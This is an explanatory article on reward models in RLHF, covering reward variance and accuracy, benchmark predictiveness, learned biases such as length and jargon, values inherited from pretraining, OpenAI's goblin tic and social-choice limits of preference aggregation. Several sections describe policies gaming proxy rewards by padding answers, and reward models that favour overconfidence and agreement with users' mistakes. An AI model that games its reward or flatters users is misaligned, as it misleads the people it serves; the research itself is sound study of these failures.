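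To test the theory, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used ArmoRM, a large public reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's outputs and outputs from an existing dataset. They also built an artificial reward model by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, the artificial model, and the true reward, with all scores normalised to the same scale.

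| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Model trained on the dataset's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

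The compressed reward was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, gains from the learned models levelled off sooner and could reverse. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

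The negative correlation is partly due to including the artificial model, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship varies with the reward models chosen. Comparing the five trained models also can't separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy on the policy's own outputs, because both fell as the share of dataset outputs rose. The clearest evidence that variance matters therefore comes from the compressed reward. It ranks outputs in the same order as the true reward, but the policy learned more slowly from it.

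High variance is not enough either. In another experiment with public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but this did not lead to a higher true reward. The best reward model differed between policies, as the third theorem predicts.

### Which tests predict the results of training

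Since accuracy leaves out so much, a benchmark is useful to a developer only if its scores predict what happens after optimisation. Early studies found that they predicted this poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive relationship between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality.

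The choice of test pairs explains part of this. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 benchmark designs using maths problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. For each of 14 reward models, they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples and plotted the proxy reward and the true reward against the amount of optimisation. They then measured the area between the two curves, relative to the area under the true one. They call this the degree of overoptimisation, though it counts any divergence, even where the true reward is still rising. Measuring it for one reward model took over 500,000 model runs, so a benchmark that predicts it with much less computation would be useful.

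The table shows how well five of the designs predicted this measure for two policies. The r² value is the share of the variation between reward models that benchmark scores account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
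| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The design in the top row, which the original RewardBench used for maths, had almost no predictive value. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by length or style without checking the maths. Rewriting the human solutions removed much of this difference. Using wrong answers from several models helped further, probably because they contain a wider range of mistakes than restyled versions of one wrong answer.

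The highest correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because the study compared 16 benchmark designs using only 14 reward models. They also concern only best-of-n sampling. One design had an r² of about 0.9 with the overoptimisation measure but only 0.74 with results after PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues therefore warn against designing benchmarks solely to predict their overoptimisation measure, and cite Goodhart's law.

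RewardBench 2 shows the same difference between best-of-n and training. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from a fixed language model, and the reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the chosen answers. Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking of the answers, and Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. The link between benchmark scores and results may be much weaker for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores had rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and that the two older benchmarks it tested predicted these results less well.

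Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO using 17 reward models and found that the benchmark was mainly useful for identifying weak reward models. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies that performed about equally well, close to a comparable model trained with DPO. Policies performed much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy.

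Some newer measures try to account for how training uses a reward model's scores. If a reward model wrongly prefers a bad answer but still scores it below the policy's average, training will usually make that answer rarer anyway. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) therefore doesn't count such mistakes against a reward model. Across 13 reward models and four language models, this adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. For reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.37 with performance after RLHF, while a score that also required sound reasoning reached 0.95. That score can't be used for ordinary reward models, which return only a number.

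A developer can use a benchmark to discard poor reward models and, for correctness-based tasks, to choose one for best-of-n. A few points' difference between two decent models is weak evidence about which will train a better policy, and even a very high score is weak evidence about performance on outputs unlike those in the test. For reinforcement learning, developers can learn more by having people compare samples from the policy itself, checking how widely the reward model's scores vary across those samples, and repeating both checks as the policy changes. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the top model's training recipe within their own setup rather than simply download the model.

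## What does a reward model reward that people did not ask for?

A comparison records which answer a person chose, but not why. A reward model has to infer the reasons from patterns across thousands of choices, and any feature that tends to accompany good answers helps it predict those choices. If careful answers are usually longer than careless ones, length is a useful clue even if no rater cares about it.

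*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a reward model that rewards length even though length has no effect on preferences. In the simulation, a hidden common cause makes the preferred answers longer. The model measures length exactly and content only roughly, and it gives length a weight of about 0.53 when the correct weight is zero.

A simpler case shows where such a weight comes from. Suppose the quality of answers has a variance of 1, and a reward model predicts it from two clues, a rough reading of the content and the answer's length. Each clue equals the true quality plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The clues are equally reliable, so the best prediction gives each a weight of 1/3. The weight on length drops to 0.08 if the variance of the noise in the content reading falls to 0.1, and climbs to 0.44 if it rises to 4. More comparisons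 of the same kind make the estimates of these weights more precise but do not lower the weight on length. It falls only if the network gets better at judging content or the data include more answers in which length and quality diverge.

During training, the policy can add words without adding quality, and in this example each extra unit of length raises its score by 1/3.

### Length

Early RLHF experiments often produced longer outputs, which researchers mostly treated as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: human judgments of WebGPT answers, upvotes on technical Stack Exchange answers, and RLCD, a set of conversations in which a language model wrote one good reply and one deliberately worse one.

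| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

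For the fourth row, the researchers grouped outputs by length into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, scores barely rose within bands, so nearly the whole gain came from a shift to longer answers. The Stack Exchange answers were already near the length limit, which left less room for this shift. For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models standing in for human raters judged the results about as good as those of ordinary PPO.

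Those simulated raters may be biased towards long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer outputs than length-only training (141 tokens against 118), yet those outputs won only 48% of comparisons with the starting model's. Length-only training also did worse without a KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to make its answers more descriptive to make them longer.

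The reward model's scores favoured longer answers far more than the labels did. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched only 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, but the scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues followed individual comparisons through training and found that the reward models never became confident about most of them. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Balancing the WebGPT data by length removed the correlation but cut accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing discards data, which lowers accuracy somewhat anyway, but that reward model had probably learned mostly to prefer longer answers.

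### Five features, compared with human judgments

People can have good reasons to prefer a longer answer, so a score that rises with length isn't necessarily wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favor length and similar features more than people do. The researchers built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it, so that both versions had been rewritten. To add jargon, for example, it changed "healthy blood pressure" to "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority view with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same public dataset from Skywork.

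On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. They favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs. They favoured lists in 89.5%, but people liked lists about as much, and the two disagreed on only around 15% of those pairs. A strong preference for a feature therefore does not by itself establish a bias. Reward models also chose flattering answers about as often as people did, though not always in the same pairs. Averaged across all five features, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

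The reward models' training data contained milder versions of some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Training on the score would exaggerate even these small preferences, even if the reward model had reproduced them exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a choice rate of 54.4% corresponds to a score gap of 0.18. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with jargon therefore always scores higher, and at λ = 10 the gap multiplies the odds of jargon by about 6. The gap for lists is 0.64, which multiplies their odds by about 600.

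The test covers only single questions in English, and machine-written padding or jargon may be cruder than what a policy would learn to produce.

### Leading reward models in 2026

Developers have since curated their data to remove some of these preferences, with mixed results. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five reward models, including the Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2. On school maths problems, they paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct answer of similar length, then with a correct answer padded to about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model, based on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias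 and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their training data had been designed to discourage verbosity and seems to have overcorrected.

All five reward models were biased against expressions of uncertainty. When the researchers opened correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one, so training on their scores would encourage a policy to sound certain when it is wrong. Scores also depended on the position of the correct option in a list and, slightly, on how closely an answer resembled the style of a particular language model. Every reward model sometimes gave higher scores to answers that agreed with a user's mistaken suggestion.

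In ordinary conversation, reward models still seem to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on votes from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, using pairs in which people chose the shorter or less formatted answer. The models agreed with the human choice in 20% to 51% of pairs, with an average of 33%. These pairs are hard by design, but a reward model that ignored style and had some grasp of content should still have agreed more than half the time.

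A Skywork model from the same series as three of the models Fein and colleagues tested has one of the lowest scores, 22.9%. The series may therefore penalise padding in maths but reward length or formatting in chat. If so, no single correction for length would work for both.

Benchmarks can hide such biases because their answers contain surface cues. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding features that give away a dataset's labels, uncovered several in RewardBench 2. Length and formatting helped identify the wrong answers in the set that tests for off-topic replies, and the wording of apologetic refusals was a very strong cue in the safety set. Only the set on precise instructions had no significant cue. Length and formatting may partly explain the leading Skywork model's near-perfect score on off-topic answers.

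Researchers also cannot test for biases they have not thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases and refine them. They found that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B often wrongly favours answers with redundant spacing or hallucinated content. Correcting one bias may also strengthen another, since features that accompany good answers tend to occur together. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a length penalty shortened a policy's answers as intended but made them more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change.

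### Values inherited from pretraining

Comparisons contain some evidence about length and jargon, but much less about questions such as whether love matters more than freedom. A reward model still scores answers to those questions. When the comparisons offer little guidance, what the underlying language model learned in pretraining can determine the score.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for biases left over from pretraining with a method called exhaustive token search. They gave a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer, which is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. In an earlier test of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons, the one based on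 Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one based on Meta's Llama favored variants of "Freedom".

The 2026 study tested ten leading reward models from RewardBench on 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. The researchers used word lists from psychology to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. On questions about the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), which is usually considered a medium effect.

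In both groups, communion words still outnumbered agency words on average among the ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

The same difference appears in the language models themselves. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

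They also used a log-ratio of probabilities, as DPO does, to treat the difference between the two models as a reward. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, their measure is

½(p + q)·(log q − log p)

The first factor keeps irrelevant tokens from dominating. A token with a one-in-a-billion chance under Gemma and a one-in-a-million chance under Llama has a log ratio of 6.9, although neither model is likely to produce it. On the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" ranked highest of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally widened with model size.

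Christian and colleagues tested whether preference training removes the gap by training their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap narrowed early, stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. With a second dataset, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons and needed roughly 100,000 to shrink the gap substantially.

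Even training on 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma. A large gap also remained between two public reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Those researchers' training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, though, and may have preserved its values too. Christian and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights and left the original network frozen, so full fine-tuning might erase more of the base model's values.

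One-word answers are an artificial test, and a difference in token scores does not show that a trained policy would behave differently. Earlier work found similar patterns in answers of a few tokens, but it is less clear whether they appear in full-length answers. If the preference does carry over, the KL penalty will not remove it, because the reference model also comes from pretraining. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, it helped to use the same base model for the reward model and the policy, but both could then inherit the same preference.

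### OpenAI's goblins

A rewarded habit can also outlast the reward and appear in contexts where the reward was never applied. OpenAI's account of why its GPT-5-series models kept mentioning goblins describes how this may have happened. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

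A larger rise in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation. Two-thirds of the mentions came from the rarely used "Nerdy" personality, where goblins appeared nearly 80 times as often per response as elsewhere. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, so they could have caused this without any effect from training. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

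OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of the creatures became more common in Nerdy samples during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The same network produces both kinds of samples, so an update that makes a word more likely in one context can make it more likely in others.

The audit showed that the reward favoured creature words and that mentions rose in both conditions. OpenAI inferred that the reward caused the rise and, more cautiously ("the evidence suggests"), that the habit then transferred. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would have been a more direct test, but OpenAI does not mention doing so. A personal blog, *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, use of "goblin" rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality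 and fell by 3.2% under the default one. If those figures are right, the spread that OpenAI saw in training had barely reached ordinary users by GPT-5.4.

Tics can also spread through reused training data, because developers often use outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This makes it plausible that reused data helped spread the tics, but OpenAI did not measure how much it contributed.

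OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction forbids Codex from talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

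## Whose values does a single score represent?

A reward model can fit its data perfectly and still represent its users poorly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the extra paragraph a slight nuisance, which lowers the answer's value to them by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 20% cannot afford college without the grant, and mentioning it raises the answer's value to them by 1. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is then 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 per user.

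If every user votes for their preferred answer, the answer without the grant wins 80% of comparisons. The reward model can match these votes exactly, and a policy trained hard on its score would almost never mention the grant. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* uses the term "preference collapse" for cases like this, where strong optimisation amplifies a majority view.

The score represents a user who picks the shorter answer four times in five, but no actual user does this. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls such a user "mythical".

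Votes carry some information about how strongly people prefer an answer if people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, choosing an answer with probability σ(c × its advantage for that user), where c measures how consistently people choose. At c = 1, the shorter answer gets 52% of the well-off users' votes and 27% of the poorer users' votes. Its overall share is 47%, so the reward model favours mentioning the grant. At c = 10, the shares are 73% and almost zero, and the shorter answer wins with 58%. Pooled votes therefore show less about how much the choice matters to people when they vote more consistently for what they prefer.

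### Fitting as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's income. They proved that when hidden context is present, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. (The Borda count is a voting rule, usually described as giving points for each place in a voter's ranking.) This happens because, at the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, and an option with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate. The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up and that the reward model can give any option any score.

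A Borda count can rank an option first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose three of five raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by three votes to two, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward model gives B the highest score. If C had not been in the data, A would have come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among Borda's known failures that it may not select an option that beats every other one head to head.

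B is a defensible winner here, since no rater puts it last. More troubling, the outcome depends on C, which all five raters consider worse than B. A developer who happened to sample many near-copies of C would strengthen B's lead. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss that can protect against such copies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the fitted scores still rank options by average benefit. Opinions about the Pell Grant don't meet this condition because they vary far more than opinions about, say, essay deadlines. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when people always vote for what they prefer, no deterministic method can recover the average-benefit ranking in every case, even from unlimited comparisons. Under Borda, raters can also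 gain by misreporting. In the example above, A's three supporters could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B.

### Unanimous preferences that the score reverses

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tested reward fitting against two standard axioms of voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets a higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the scores produce that ranking. Borda satisfies the first axiom but fails the second, as the example with A, B and C shows.

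Real reward models cannot give every answer an arbitrary score, because they have to generalise from features of the text. Ge and colleagues proved that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley-Terry fitting fails both axioms, as does fitting with almost any other convex loss.

A reward model can penalise a quality that every rater values, even when it fits the vote shares exactly. Suppose all raters like accuracy a little, 60% love formal language and 40% hate it. In the first of two comparisons, the answers are equally accurate but one is one unit more formal, and 60% of raters choose it. In the second, one answer is two units more formal and one unit more accurate. It also gets 60%, because opinions about formality decide every vote. The first result gives formality a weight of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. In the second, twice that weight plus the weight on accuracy must also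 equal 0.41, so accuracy gets a weight of −0.41. Adding comparisons that isolate accuracy would correct the error in this example, but Ge and colleagues' proof covers cases in which raters rank all the candidate answers, including the pair they agree about.

The proof applies most directly to a reward model whose underlying network stays frozen. Developers who train the whole network can change the features as well as the weights, which should make such failures rarer.

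### How much average welfare can be lost

Axioms show that something can go wrong but not how much it matters. Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means people could get half the benefit that was available. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and people choose with consistency c, as above. (The paper writes β for c.)

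If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2)·(1 + e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−c))

which approaches c/2 as c grows. The proof constructs a population in which the votes carry no information. With c = 5, suppose 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from a special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.02 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. The minority's near-certain votes exactly balance the majority's near-random ones, so every pair splits 50–50. The special answer has 2.5 times the average utility of the others, and nothing in the votes identifies it.

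Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, instead of fitting a score. Standard RLHF does worse:

| Consistency c | Best possible guarantee (Nash learning) | Upper bound for RLHF with no KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

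Without a KL limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion lies between the two columns, and for large c it is at least about c. With a KL limit, which keeps the policy near the reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with c. For some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, it is unbounded even at a fixed c. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis.

The KL limit does harm here because an answer's score depends on which answers it is compared with, and the policy may never produce those answers. In the constructed example, raters mostly see answers a and b compared with a third answer that the reference model almost never writes. A tiny minority loves b, so b beats the third answer slightly more often than a does and gets the higher score. The KL limit prevents the policy from switching to the third answer, so the policy moves to b, although a has far higher average utility. The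 example requires the compared answers to differ greatly from what the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

Losses on real preferences may be much smaller than these bounds. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) simulated one comparison per person from human ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. But choosing among four coffees is far simpler than choosing among answers to a medical or political question.

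### Who the raters are

Outsiders seldom know whose preferences a commercial reward model is trained on. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert calls data collection the most opaque part of modern post-training and notes that very few open models are released with their human preference data and the methods used to produce it.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 100. The sample still leaned white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. The researchers asked for conversations about values and controversial subjects as well as ordinary ones. The models' rankings depended on who rated them. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model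 ranked seven places higher among those in Africa.

Kirk and colleagues simulated different groups choosing one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the US sample was no lower than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. No model was the favourite of more than 45% of US participants, even though each participant chose from at most four.

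The models in PRISM date from 2023, but people disagree about newer ones too. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among Britons under 35 and tenth among those 55 and over. A developer who balanced raters by ethnicity and politics but hired mostly young people would miss the largest of these differences. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. Short conversations may reveal little about those qualities.

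A representative set of raters cannot express a preference for an answer they never see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers written to reflect different values, such as religious or secular comfort for a grieving person. People's choices varied widely in every country, while the answers of 21 language models, given in English, clustered around secular and individualist values. Only 41% of people scored within the range the models covered.

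When developers draw four answers from one of these models for raters to compare, 60% to 80% of the sets contain no answer that reflects traditional values, or none that emphasises security. A reward model can't learn from comparing the answers in those sets that some people want such answers. Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Training on those sets also captured differing preferences better than training on answers sampled from all 21 models. Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

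### Whose opinions the scores match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every possible answer to opinion-survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how closely these matched the answers of different groups of people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the reward model. A high figure may not reflect shared views, because a reward model that scored all options equally would produce an even spread of percentages, which can resemble the answers of a divided public.

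On US survey questions, different reward models tended to favour the same groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. By contrast, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites work in which language models' opinions correlated more closely with those of liberal, educated and Western groups. Inferring a reward model's politics from a chatbot's is therefore risky. Elle gathered most of her data in 2024, and the reward models she tested are old by now. When she told them which group to answer for, their scores barely changed.

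Scores can also depend on the user's identity. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a reward model scored the same response about 0.24 higher when the prompt described a white or male person. A constant bonus like this has no effect under GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt with each other. But the reward model also gave higher scores to content tailored to the demographic details in the prompt, which trains a policy to answer different groups differently.

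### Preferences and values

Even with better sampling and a better voting rule, the policy would still be trained to satisfy preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor representation of even one person's values. A preference only ranks two options, and people construct it, often on the spot, from reasons and richer concepts such as honesty, humour or health. Someone may choose a blunt review of a business plan because it is honest, or because it is short. A reward model must distinguish these reasons to predict what that person would want from a condolence letter. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that a comparison does not record whether raters are expressing a personal taste or a view of the public good.

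Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a single number makes all values commensurable. In their example, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. A reward model can only record this as a tie, which any slight improvement to one option would break. If a small cash bonus added 0.1 to the score for emigrating, a policy at λ = 10 would recommend it 2.7 times as often as staying, even though the person might reasonably find the choice as hard as before.

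Their third complaint is that raters usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for instance whether it follows the instructions, and such judgments may not carry over to an assistant that advises someone for years while their preferences change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people affected. In practice that could mean training on written principles. They accept a single reward for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or helping with maths homework, where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

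Economists made related points long before reward models existed. Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choices differ from preferences, and Albert Hirschman's 1984 argument that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker, for example, may wish not to want cigarettes. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises developers for substituting preferences for values based on the economic theory that Sen attacked.

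The practical reply is that developers need some evidence of what people value, and choices are the most usable kind they have. Choices are cheap to collect, concern actual outputs, and can contradict a developer's theory of what users want. Negotiated standards also have to be interpreted case by case, and someone has to judge whether each interpretation is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that AI systems could infer people's values partly from their decisions, though they doubt that decisions alone contain enough information.

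How well this reply works depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment, raters who supply evidence the designers lack, and raters who have the authority to decide. If raters are giving fallible reports of a fact, such as whether a summary is accurate, pooling their votes makes sense and disagreement is mostly error. If they have authority over a contested question, the pool has to be representative and someone must justify the voting rule. The reply supports treating raters' choices as evidence, but it gives much less support to maximising a score fitted to them. Evidence can be weighed against other considerations, whereas maximising a score gives no weight to anything the score omits.

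### What the repairs cost

The most direct way to fix the Pell Grant problem is to ask people to rate how good each answer is instead of choosing between answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a model fitted to such ratings does recover the average. However, ratings are noisier than choices, and Kirk and colleagues warn that they are harder to compare between people, since one person's 80 may be another's 60. Ratings also give more influence to anyone who holds extreme views or exaggerates. Developers could instead give the reward model the relevant fact, here the student's income, but they would have to know which fact matters, and users would have to be willing to disclose it.

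Even when the hidden context is unknown, a reward model can flag disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which judge helpfulness and half harmlessness, without labelling which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. They did not train a policy on these scores. Using the bottom of the range also penalises any answer that a minority strongly dislikes, so it could favour bland answers to political or religious questions.

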